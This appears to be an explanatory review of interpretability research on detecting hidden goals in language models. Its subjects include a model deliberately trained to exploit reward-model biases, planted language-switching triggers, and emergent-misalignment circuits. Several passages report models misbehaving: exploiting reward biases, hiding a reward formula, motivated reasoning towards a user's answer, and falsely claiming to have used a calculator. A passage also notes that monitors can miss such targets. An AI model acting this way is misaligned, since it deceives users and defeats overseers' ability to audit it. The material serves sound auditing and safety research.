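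*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, presents early results on multitoken transcoders, which are one way to describe work that attention heads share. Each feature reads an activation at one position and writes to another, using its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When the researchers restricted every feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, which suggests that heads share work. In a related test, one SAE trained on two attention layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs, so some of the sharing may extend across layers. But multitoken transcoders reuse the model's attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns arise.

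*Low-rank sparse attention*, or Lorsa, replaces the attention patterns as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trains thousands of small heads, few of them active at once, to imitate an attention layer. In automated tests, these heads were about as easy to interpret as SAE features. They were also better for tracing features that several of the original heads compute together. A team at Fudan University has combined Lorsa heads with transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's online tool *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* draws the resulting graphs and lists the query-key feature pairs behind each attention node. Like transcoders, Lorsa heads may produce the right output through a different computation from the one the original model uses.

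Another option is to simplify the model itself. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training GPT-2 with a penalty on the number of key-query pairs through which information flows, and adjusted the penalty to keep the prediction loss close to its original level. The final model used 0.22 per cent of the possible pairs. Accounting for 90 per cent of a connection in an attribution graph took, on average, 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original GPT-2. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80 per cent of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

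Extra training to make a model sparse makes attention much easier to trace, and it cut the time to analyse a graph from hours to minutes. But it produces a different model, which may do the same task in another way. In the sparse GPT-2, features for "opposite" mainly affected the keys, whereas in Haiku they acted through the queries. That may be only because the models and prompts were different. Even so, an auditor who made a model sparse would have to check that any hidden objective, and the mechanism behind it, were still present afterwards.

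### From one prompt to a head's usual role

QK attributions explain one act of attention at a time, and researchers have to read and group the feature pairs themselves. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that shows what a head attends to across a large body of text. They used it to examine the head that selects multiple-choice answers in Haiku, and found no multiple-choice questions among the texts where the head was most active.

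The head seems to have a more general role. Its keys match features that mark some content as relevant, and its queries match features that indicate the model is about to produce content of that kind. It does this when the model labels the sentiment of a text or continues a dialogue, for example, with entirely different features each time. If the sycophantic model relied on such a head to pick out what reward models score highly, the evidence for the goal would be in the features the head matched, since the head would not be specific to that goal.

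Luger and colleagues think that this head has a single role, but they have checked only a few examples. Another head in Haiku has at least three unrelated roles. It connects the pieces of long words, the pieces of years, and line breaks. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither its attention patterns nor the QK attributions had shown this limit.

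The word a head attends to can also be misleading. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in an unrelated phrase. QK attribution showed that a feature for Zambia was active on "a", where an earlier head had put it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits other evidence that this head compares places and responds when they don't belong together. Likewise, a head might attend to an innocuous word in a user's request because an earlier head had stored information about the user's wishes there. HeadVis still examines only one pair of positions at a time, so it doesn't show when attention depends on competition among several positions.

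*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduces UNPACK, a method that automates more of the tracing. It starts with an output and passes credit for it back through the model. At every attention head, it divides the credit among whatever shaped the query, the key and the value, so the same trace covers both where the head attended and what it carried. The researchers tested it on GPT-2 small with sentences that mention two people, such as Alice and Bob, and then name Bob again as the giver of a drink. The model should name Alice as the recipient. Earlier work had shown that certain heads suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. UNPACK found these suppressing heads on the query side every time, usually ranked first, but on the key side only 48 per cent of the time, typically ranked tenth.

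However, credit can differ from causal effect. Parts of the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, even those without the task. To identify the parts that matter for the task, Chen and colleagues compared sentences that repeat a name with similar ones that don't. Without the repeated name, credit fell sharply for the heads known to do the task but hardly changed for the first layer.

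This comparison works for a task that is present in some prompts and absent in others. A standing goal that influenced almost every answer might receive credit on every prompt, and so look like part of the constant background. Comparing the sycophantic model with the informed model on the same prompts would be a better test, because it would not require a prompt in which the goal is absent.

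## How a hidden objective acts on the model's answers

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic drew attribution graphs for the sycophantic model itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces three of its biased answers to find out whether and how a representation of reward-model biases leads to them. The graphs cover the steps between the representation and the answer, which the audits hadn't traced, but they don't explain attention.

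### A concept that every conversation activates

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on the sycophantic model. The training text included the invented documents about reward models but no conversations between a user and an assistant. In this kind of text, one feature was active almost only in passages about the Oxford study or the biases it describes.

Lindsey and colleagues then ran the model on 100 short questions and statements laid out as conversations, and the feature was active on all 100. When they removed the conversational format and kept the words, the feature was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. (One of the biases concerns poems.) They conclude that the concept has become part of the Assistant, the character the model plays in conversations.

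The researchers found five more features that seemed related to the biases, though the passages that activated these most were harder to interpret. They identified them partly by the words the features promote, such as those about voting or safe drinking water, and partly by the strong input the features receive from the first feature. These features were active in 19 to 100 per cent of the conversations and in at most 3 per cent of the unformatted texts. The graphs show the first feature exciting the others, which is unsurprising because input from the first feature was one of the selection criteria.

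Leaving conversations out of the transcoder's training text may have been important. Marks and colleagues found that their SAEs learned worse features for the biases even when conversations made up just 3.4 per cent of the training data. They suspect that different aspects of the Assistant had merged into a single feature. A sparsity penalty would encourage this merging, as it did with the red triangle, if the concept of reward-model biases is active whenever the concept of the Assistant is. The invented documents separate the two concepts because they discuss the biases in text that the Assistant isn't writing.

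### A poem and a list of law schools

The first graph is for a request to write a one-line poem. The model writes the poem and then adds a rhyme about the task, beginning "And now". It adds such a rhyme about 85 per cent of the time, although this is one of the five held-out biases. The graph traces the word "And", because the model could have ended its answer there instead. Features for conversations and for AI activate the bias features. The bias features and a group of poetry features together activate features for adding something to a text that seems finished. Some of these promote the words "And now".

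In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers tested the graph by setting the bias features to −10 times their normal activation. After this poem, the probability of a rhyme about the task fell from about 48 to 12 per cent. The model usually stopped instead, as the probability of the marker that opens the user's next turn rose from 23 to 73 per cent.

In the second example, a user asks for the top law schools. The model lists five, praises them and starts a new paragraph. The researchers sampled 50 continuations from there. In 42 per cent, the model told the user to call 911 if they witness a crime, which is another held-out bias. In 56 per cent, it encouraged the user to vote, which is a trained bias, but one meant for discussions of politics.

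The bias features again get their input from features for conversations and AI. Together with features for law, they promote openings such as "Remember" and "By the way" and activate features for reporting things to the authorities and for voting. When the researchers again inhibited the bias features to −10 times their normal level, advice to call 911 fell to 6 per cent and encouragement to vote fell to zero.

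The feature supplied the content of the objective. Without it, the graph would show the chat format leading to an afterthought, but nothing would connect that afterthought to reward models. The comparison with unformatted text had already shown what the trigger was. The graphs also showed which concepts the bias features combine with and which later features they act through. This explains how a concept active in every conversation can lead to a rhyme after a poem and to emergency advice after a list of law schools.

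The interventions also had effects in the expected direction, unlike some steering with SAE features. Marks and colleagues had promised work on methods that seemed to avoid that problem. However, the puzzling SAE results concerned biases that none of the three published graphs covers.

### Two sources of chocolate

In the third example, the user asks for the best soup ingredient in one word. The model has a trained bias towards including chocolate in recipes, and its top answer is "Chocolate", with a probability of 49 per cent, followed by "Vegetables" with 11 per cent.

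The bias features weakly promote "Chocolate", both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Features that are active on recipes without any chocolate, such as a group for herbs and aromatics, promote the word more strongly and without any input from the bias features. Lindsey and colleagues infer that training produced a hardwired tendency to mention chocolate whenever food comes up, and also strengthened the general mechanism that covers the other biases.

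The two pathways correspond to two kinds of desire that philosophers distinguish. Suppose a man orders Riesling at dinner because his boss likes it. If he learned that she now preferred Burgundy, he would order that. Another man began ordering Riesling for the same reason, but it has become a habit, and he would keep ordering it even if his boss's taste changed. The first man wants to order whatever his boss likes, under that description, which makes his desire *de dicto*. Marks and colleagues define reward-model sycophancy as a *de dicto* desire to do what reward models rate highly. The general pathway could serve such a desire. The pathway through herbs is more like the second man's habit, because it doesn't depend on what the model believes about reward models.

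The model had learned partly a quirk about food and partly a general objective, but a researcher might notice only the quirk after tracing the soup answer, or only the objective after tracing the poem. The general mechanism probably helps the model exploit trained biases too, because when Marks and colleagues trained the model without the invented documents, it exploited even those biases relatively little.

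When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the bias features, the top answer changed to "Vegetables", at 38 per cent. This effect is surprisingly large for a weak pathway, but the strength of the intervention could explain it. Without the intervention, "Chocolate" leads "Vegetables" by the natural logarithm of 49/11, or about 1.5, in the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Suppose the bias features contribute 0.5 of this lead, in proportion to their activation. Setting them to zero would reduce the lead to 1, so the model would still prefer "Chocolate". Setting them to −3 times their normal level would reduce the lead by 2 and put "Vegetables" ahead by 0.5.

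The same caution applies to the other two examples, where the researchers set the features to −10 times their normal level. The results show that the bias features can strongly affect these answers, but not how many of the rhymes or reminders would disappear if the features were merely inactive.

### Whether the feature is the goal

The bias feature can reasonably be called the model's goal, because it represents what the goal is about and is active whatever the user asks. Inhibiting it along with the related features weakens several otherwise unrelated behaviours, including two that the researchers never trained directly. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model is "thinking" about the biases whenever it acts as the Assistant. If this reading is correct, an auditor could find the goal by listing the features active in every conversation and steering with each one.

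Such a list would also contain features that nobody would call goals. The same researchers found that in ordinary Haiku, the features for declining to answer are active by default because they get direct input from features for the chat format. It would be odd to infer from this that Haiku has a goal of not answering questions.

Inhibiting features doesn't identify the goal either. Presumably, suppressing the poetry features would prevent the rhyme about the poem, and suppressing the conversation features would weaken all the biased answers. The bias features are better candidates for the goal because they also represent what the biased answers have in common, which is that reward models supposedly like them.

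On the second reading, the feature is only knowledge, and the goal is the learned connection from being the Assistant, through the biases, to an action. The best evidence for this is that the same feature is active when the sycophantic model processes a document about the Oxford study, even though the model is then predicting the next word of an article and has no reward model score to raise. So the feature can be active without the model pursuing the goal. If we instead define the goal as the feature's activity during conversations, the goal depends on what activates the feature and what the feature then affects, which is close to the second reading.

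Lindsey and colleagues think fine-tuning most likely created the link between the Assistant and the biases, because linking them was the simplest way to produce the rewarded behaviour. But their published analysis covers only the finished model, and the link could instead have formed during training on the documents, which are about AI assistants.

A test on the informed model could settle this. Researchers could run the model on the same 100 conversations and, if the bias feature was inactive, activate it artificially at its usual strength in the sycophantic model. If the informed model then began to add rhymes to its poems, it must already have had the pathway from the concept to the behaviour, perhaps because the documents had taught it which behaviour goes with which subject. The second stage of training would then have changed mainly when the concept is active, and the first reading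 would be nearly right. If the informed model's answers stayed the same, the second stage must also have built the pathway.

The feature might instead already be active in the informed model's conversations. That model exploits the biases hardly more than ordinary Haiku does, so the difference between it and the model that does exploit them would have to lie in the feature's effects. This would be the clearest evidence for the second reading.

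Some evidence suggests that features change from stage to stage in ways that are hard to predict from the finished model. *When are concealment features learned*, a forum post about a model trained in similar stages, tracks several features that may help the model hide what it knows. After training on the documents alone, one feature had a stronger effect than in the finished model, but the effect fell sharply at the next stage. Two features for deflecting questions had almost no effect until the last stage. The post is about concealment, not the pursuit of high scores, so it doesn't show when the link to the Assistant formed.

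For now, the second reading fits the sycophantic model better, because the feature alone doesn't show whether the model is reading about the biases or acting on them. But the connection runs through the feature, and inhibiting the bias features disrupts it. The two readings are also closer than they seem, because the connections that lead to a concept determine when it is active.

### What made this objective easy to trace

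The invented documents stated the objective explicitly. They gave the transcoder examples of the concept apart from the Assistant, and the researchers used passages from them to label the feature. Marks and colleagues expect real objectives to arise from a mixture of training data that may never state them. If rewards alone produced a goal that was active in every conversation, a dictionary might have no basis for separating the goal from the Assistant. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether their method can find subtler goals of this kind.

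The researchers also knew the objective in advance, so they could look for a feature about reward models, pick answers that showed known biases, and trace the words at which those biases began. An auditor without this knowledge would have to choose which words to trace from the thousands in the model's answers, most of which have nothing to do with the objective.

The three graphs cover four of the 52 biases, and each graph explains a single word. None of them covers the bias against admitting to flaws in training, so they don't show how the model conceals its objective. They also contain error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method has a very significant chance of missing the computation that matters for safety, and that finding nothing wrong should only modestly reduce concern about a model.

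### Circuits in other trained models

Later studies have traced circuits in other models with implanted behaviours, although most of these are not goals. Several of the studies are on Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers in the training text. One trigger, nine tokens of Latin, makes the 8-billion-parameter model continue an English text in French.

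*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models of three sizes and found that the attention heads that help process the triggers overlap substantially with those that normally handle the language of the text. The models form a representation of the trigger early, between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way through their layers. Training seems to have connected the new triggers to existing circuits. This resembles the account in which fine-tuning tied the Assistant to a concept the sycophantic model already had.

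A representation of what the model is about to do can be hard to find even when the circuit is known. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the signal in the 8-billion-parameter model passes through a bottleneck at the trigger's last token. Linear probes for language still classified the activations as English through the middle and late layers, so anyone using them to watch for French would have had little warning. *LLM Forensics* (2026) notes that corrupting the bottleneck weakens the trigger but can also damage the model's normal abilities.

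A trigger that only switches the language resembles the hardwired pathway to chocolate more than it resembles a general objective. Emergent misalignment is closer to a general objective because it affects answers on many subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately and found that some of the same attention heads recurred. In each version, replacing the contributions of five selected heads with those from the original model reduced misaligned answers more than replacing other heads in the same layers did.

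This intervention has an advantage over setting features to −10 times their normal level, because it restores what the model would have computed before fine-tuning. Researchers could do the same with the sycophantic model, using contributions from the informed model. The recurring heads also suggest that fine-tuning may partly change attention. Anthropic's graphs of the sycophantic model would show the effects of such a change but not explain them.

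*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) presents a way to graph only the computation that fine-tuning changed. The features in its graphs represent differences between an original model and its fine-tuned version, and they influence one another and the output through the original model's computation. If researchers compared the informed and sycophantic models this way, the graph should show what the second stage of training added. But it might leave out the concept of reward-model biases, which the informed model already had. Influence that passed through that concept would appear as a connection between two other features, and an auditor might not recognise that the connection involved reward models.

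## Goals that last for one task: planned words, target answers and destinations

The sycophantic model's objective seems to be active in every conversation, so researchers can't compare conversations with and without it. Goals that last for a single task are easier to study. When a model is finishing a rhyme, defending an answer or crossing a maze, researchers can change the word, answer or destination it is working towards and see whether its steps change too.

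### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvising, where a model settles on a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, from planning, where it chooses the rhyme first and writes towards it.

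In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues found that important features in their graph for the word "rabbit" were active on the line break, before the second line had begun, although they had expected the graph to show improvisation. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

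The researchers then intervened at one token at a time, suppressing both candidate features and raising a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. Suppressing the candidate features at other tokens could have had little effect, since they are inactive there, but raising "green" might have changed the last word from any token.

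The planned word also affects the words that come before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which raise the probability of "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. Haiku led up to the word in different ways. After a line about moonlight, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", and after one about a bot named Claude, "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". One of the published examples ends in "hare", so the feature may stand for the animal as well as the word.

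The planned word does well on three of the four tests for a goal. Researchers can identify it from the activations, changing it changes the line, and the model reaches the same word by different means depending on how the poem starts. It does less well on persistence, because it has no further use after the couplet. Even within the couplet, the candidate features are active only at the line break, so while Haiku writes "His hunger was", the target is a stored activation that later positions can reach through attention.

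The features are ordinary. The one for "green" is active on that word in many kinds of text, including on misspellings of it. It becomes a target because of where it is active and what it affects, so a list of active features alone would not distinguish a word the model plans to write from one it has just read.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan.

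### Rhymes in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without transcoders. To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", for example, they took the average activation at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added a multiple of the difference at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme about as often as the models normally rhyme, except in a few of the models that were worst at rhyming.

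The researchers also tested whether the second line prepares for its rhyming word. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Models recovered the new rhyme from lines written under steering about as well as they recovered the original rhyme from ordinary lines.

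This doesn't quite show that the models choose a destination in advance. Steering at "sick" may make a model continue as if the word were "pain", and a word's sound could influence the whole next line without the model having chosen how that line will end. The line break is a better place to test for planning because it has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from earlier tokens. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to steering at the line break.

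*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a model can represent a rhyme at the line break without using it there. Linear probes could read the coming rhyme at that position in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. The researchers then replaced the activation there with one from a line that ended differently. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in 63 per cent of completions at the most effective layer, and five attention heads were mainly responsible for bringing the rhyme to the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect at any layer, because these models continued to use information from the rhyming word itself. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between the models is very large. An auditor who relied on probes would have attributed the same plan to all three.

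Successful steering can mislead researchers about when a model makes its choice. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) first reported reproducing Haiku's result in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In a correction that July, Jacopin reported that the line break has no causal effect in these models. The intervention works at the last token before the rhyming word, when only that word is left to choose.

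### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning in a way that rules out such cases. A model plans if it has a representation of a later word or concept that causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that prepares for it (backward planning). Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", and already represents Austin at the word "Texas". If that representation leads the model to write "Austin", it has planned forward. It probably hasn't planned backward, since it would write "is" whatever the capital was.

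Being able to predict a later word from a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model planned it. In one experiment, models had to continue a story by introducing a new animal. For some of them, a probe could predict the animal fairly well before the model began its sentence. But when the researchers copied in activations from a prompt that led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10 per cent of the time. The words leading up to the animal weren't specific to it either. One sentence introduced a "small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many other animals.

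The main experiments used five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were sometimes right, and the largest wrote "an" more than 80 per cent of the time when it was correct. In another task, the models had to write "is" before the number 1 and "are" before larger numbers. Models with at least 8 billion parameters did this perfectly. The smaller ones could work out the number but produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

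To find the mechanism, Hanna and Ameisen drew attribution graphs using a separate transcoder for each MLP layer. In the largest model, features for "accountant" excite features for saying "an". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where they had been right. Multiplying them by five where the models had been wrong made "an" much more likely, including in the two mid-sized models, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so "accountant" promotes "an" through those other features and not merely because the two directions are similar.

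The planned noun passes the tests of decodability and use, but the evidence on recombination is mixed. When the researchers steered with the same features in a separate experiment, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put the right article before it. The models also need to keep the target for only two words.

The Qwen-3 models did less well on couplets, which require a longer plan. Features that mark the approaching end of the second line direct attention back to the end of the first, which brings the rhyming sound forward. When the features for that sound were changed, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, while the largest normally rhymes about 60 per cent of the time. But the words before the rhyme didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan their rhymes forward but show little sign of planning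 backward.

This seems to conflict with the results of Maar and colleagues, whose 23 models included several from the Qwen3 family, but the tests differ. In Maar and colleagues' test, the model fills in a missing word, and a slight influence of the rhyme on the line would be enough for it to beat chance. Hanna and Ameisen compared the altered line with the original while steering towards the new rhyme in both, and strong steering could hide a modest difference. Their rule for finding rhyme features also misses many of them. Both results would make sense if the rhyme influences Qwen's lines slightly but doesn't organise them as "rabbit" organises Haiku's.

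The largest Qwen model showed hints of more planning, sometimes preparing for a word with a short phrase such as "in the night". When the researchers steered it towards such words in simple stories, about one output in ten was coherent, contained the word and led up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training gives models little reason to plan. While a model learns to predict text, the text supplies the right article even when the model would have written the wrong one. Reinforcement learning may give it more reason to plan, because it then has to continue from its own mistakes. Their study covers only small models, so it doesn't rule out more planning in larger ones.

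### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In the hard maths problem from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Haiku has to multiply cos(23423) by 5. The user claims to have worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute this cosine, at least not directly, but its written reasoning gives the value as 0.8, which leads to the user's answer of 4.

According to the graph, Haiku finds the intermediate result it needs, 0.8, by dividing the user's suggested answer, 4, by 5, the number it will multiply by next. The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.755, so someone checking the reasoning might think Haiku had simply rounded it to 0.8. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

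Haiku behaved differently when the problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph shows it taking the square root of 64, which is 8. A different suggestion from the user led to some second-guessing but never to a wrong answer. In a third example, Haiku had to find the same cosine without a suggested answer. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it doesn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. Perhaps Haiku follows a suggestion when it can't work out the answer, though a few prompts can't establish this.

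Of these cases, the suggested answer is the strongest example of recombination. The model combines the target with the next step of the calculation to work out how to reach it, whereas a fixed habit of writing 0.8 would not adjust to a new suggestion. The graph shows what Haiku was aiming at, but not why it attended to the suggestion.

Mirtaheri and Belkin provide evidence on how such a target lasts through longer reasoning. They gave three open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint, and looked for cases where the hint changed the answer. Probes could predict these cases before a model had written any reasoning, scoring 65 to 82 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50.

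They also trained probes to identify which option the hint favoured. In one test on Qwen-3-8B, accuracy in a middle layer was 99 per cent at the start of the reasoning, near the chance level of 25 per cent halfway through, and 95 per cent near the end. A target can apparently fade from the current activations and return, perhaps because later positions can still attend to the hint in the prompt. A monitor that checked only the middle of the reasoning would miss the target. In two of the three models, probes at the end of the reasoning identified the hinted option very accurately even when the model had not followed the hint, so these probes couldn't show whether the model was pursuing that option.

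### A destination on a grid

Arghal and colleagues prompted GPT-OSS-20B with a grid whose goal square was marked G and instructed it to reach that square in as few steps as possible. Rotating or reflecting the grid didn't significantly change the model's performance, so the model wasn't relying on a preference for one direction.

The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before and just after it reasoned about its next move. Before reasoning, the probe identified about 75 per cent of the squares correctly. It nearly always found the goal, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. After reasoning, accuracy on the grid fell to about 60 per cent, while accuracy in decoding the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Sequences of five or more moves were easier to decode before reasoning, but even then the probe got all of the first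 five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time (chance is about 0.1 per cent). Reasoning seems to turn a rough picture of the whole grid into a decision about the next step.

Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent were. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many of the model's mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

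This explanation is plausible, but the match is weaker than it looks. About 87 per cent of the moves fitted the real grid, slightly more than fitted the decoded map. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid, so the model must have used information that the probe missed. Some mistakes will also fit an inaccurate map by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good on an open grid.

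The experiments also don't show that the model uses what the probes found. The researchers copied in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. When they did this at a single layer, the model's move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it. However, copying them at the tokens that describe the grid is much like showing the model a different grid, and copying them just before the answer is much like copying a finished decision.

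The destination therefore passes the decodability test, but the evidence that the model uses it comes mainly from behaviour. The evidence for recombination is also mainly behavioural. For example, the model fetched a key far less often when there was no door to open. The persistence test hardly applies, because the prompt shows the goal square again before every move.

### Why a target says little about a lasting motive

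In each of these cases, the target depends on the prompt. The first line of the couplet sets the rhyme, the user suggests the 4, and the instructions mark the goal square. With a different prompt, the model would have a different target or none. The ability to take up a target and work towards it carries over to the next conversation, so it must be in the weights. A taxi driver has this ability too. She keeps the passenger's address in mind, chooses streets that lead there, finds another way when a road is closed, and forgets the address once the passenger gets out. Someone watching her route could easily work out where she is going but would learn very little about why she drives a taxi.

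The same target can also serve different motives. One model might plan to end a line with "rabbit" because the user asked for a couplet, and another because it believes that reward models give rhymes high scores. Both could have identical features at the line break, so researchers would have to vary the reasons for rhyming to tell the motives apart.

Mirtaheri and Belkin gave models hints that attributed the answer to an expert, presented it as the model's own earlier reply, or put it in a formatting tag. The supposed earlier reply changed the most answers. This points towards consistency more than deference to authority, since the expert's opinion might have changed the most answers if the models were mainly deferring. The hints may differ in how forceful they are, but comparing a model's responses to different reasons for the same answer is better evidence of its motives than finding the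 answer in its activations.

A circuit that handles one kind of target may not handle others. Hanna and Ameisen found that models use different mechanisms to choose "an" and to complete a couplet, and they think models acquire planning abilities piecemeal. A model that plans in one task may therefore not plan in another, and the ability to plan in either task doesn't imply that a lasting goal directs both.

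A hidden goal might never produce a single revealing word, like "rabbit", that researchers could trace. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. Researchers would find a direction in activation space that corresponds to the action, then trace what caused the activity along it. They could then check whether the same concept drives such actions across unrelated tasks, as a standing goal should.

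## Reading goals from reportable states, written descriptions and weights

Researchers need a word or an action to start from when they trace a goal through an attribution graph, and they don't have one for a goal that nobody suspects. Anthropic has developed two methods that describe the contents of an activation in words, which an auditor can read before forming a hypothesis. Like features and graphs, these methods cover only what is active on the text being processed. Other researchers decompose the weights, which hold a lasting goal even when it is inactive.

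### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of

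L = ‖h − ĥ‖²

This is an autoencoder like an SAE, but its encoding is a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of feature activations. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a more accurate reconstruction.

The loss does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. In some early runs, they degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore start both networks as copies of the model under study. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a model reading the text would be "thinking about" and train both networks on its summaries before reinforcement learning. The reconstructions account for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after this warm-up, and 60 to 80 per cent after reinforcement learning. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduces the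 variance explained only slightly, so the information seems to be in their meaning and not in a private code.

The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. These errors stayed about equally common throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. But these findings concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, while a claim about the model's motives needs other evidence.

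One kind comes from editing a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. It then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. This resembles a devaluation experiment, since the model's choice changed with the value it attached to an outcome. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

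The timing of a description can also matter. In another test, a calculator tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported a simpler explanation, that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and attended more to its own result than to the tool's.

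### Finding the sycophantic model's objective

In the original audit of the sycophantic model, every successful team relied on its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder and an SAE for this model on generic text, without the invented documents. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model with different combinations of tools. An investigation counted as a success if it established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon.

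Investigators with the autoencoder could succeed using only conversation and its descriptions. Typically, they got the model to show a bias, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. These descriptions appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The SAE didn't reliably help. It had features for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea that connects them.

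The verbalizer could have supplied the information about the Oxford study from its own weights instead of reading it from the activation, since it started as a copy of the sycophantic model. An autoencoder trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but not reward models, whereas one trained on activations from just before the midpoint mentioned both. This is evidence against that explanation, because the layer should matter less if the verbalizer were only repeating information from its weights. A more direct test would be to give it activations from ordinary Haiku and see whether it still mentioned reward models.

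Even a correct description may reflect what a model knows rather than a goal it has. When the informed model happens to add chocolate to a recipe, descriptions of its activations might contain the same label. The descriptions helped investigators connect a bias they had noticed with the general idea, but didn't help them find significantly more biases.

The method also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each activation then needs a description of about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical.

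### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers questions about activations, and does not have to describe everything in them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question. At an early layer, they add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

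h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The formula gives v the same length as h, so activations from different sources have a similar effect. The oracle learns from about a million examples, in which it answers questions about instructions that the other model received, classifies texts, or predicts the words before or after the activations.

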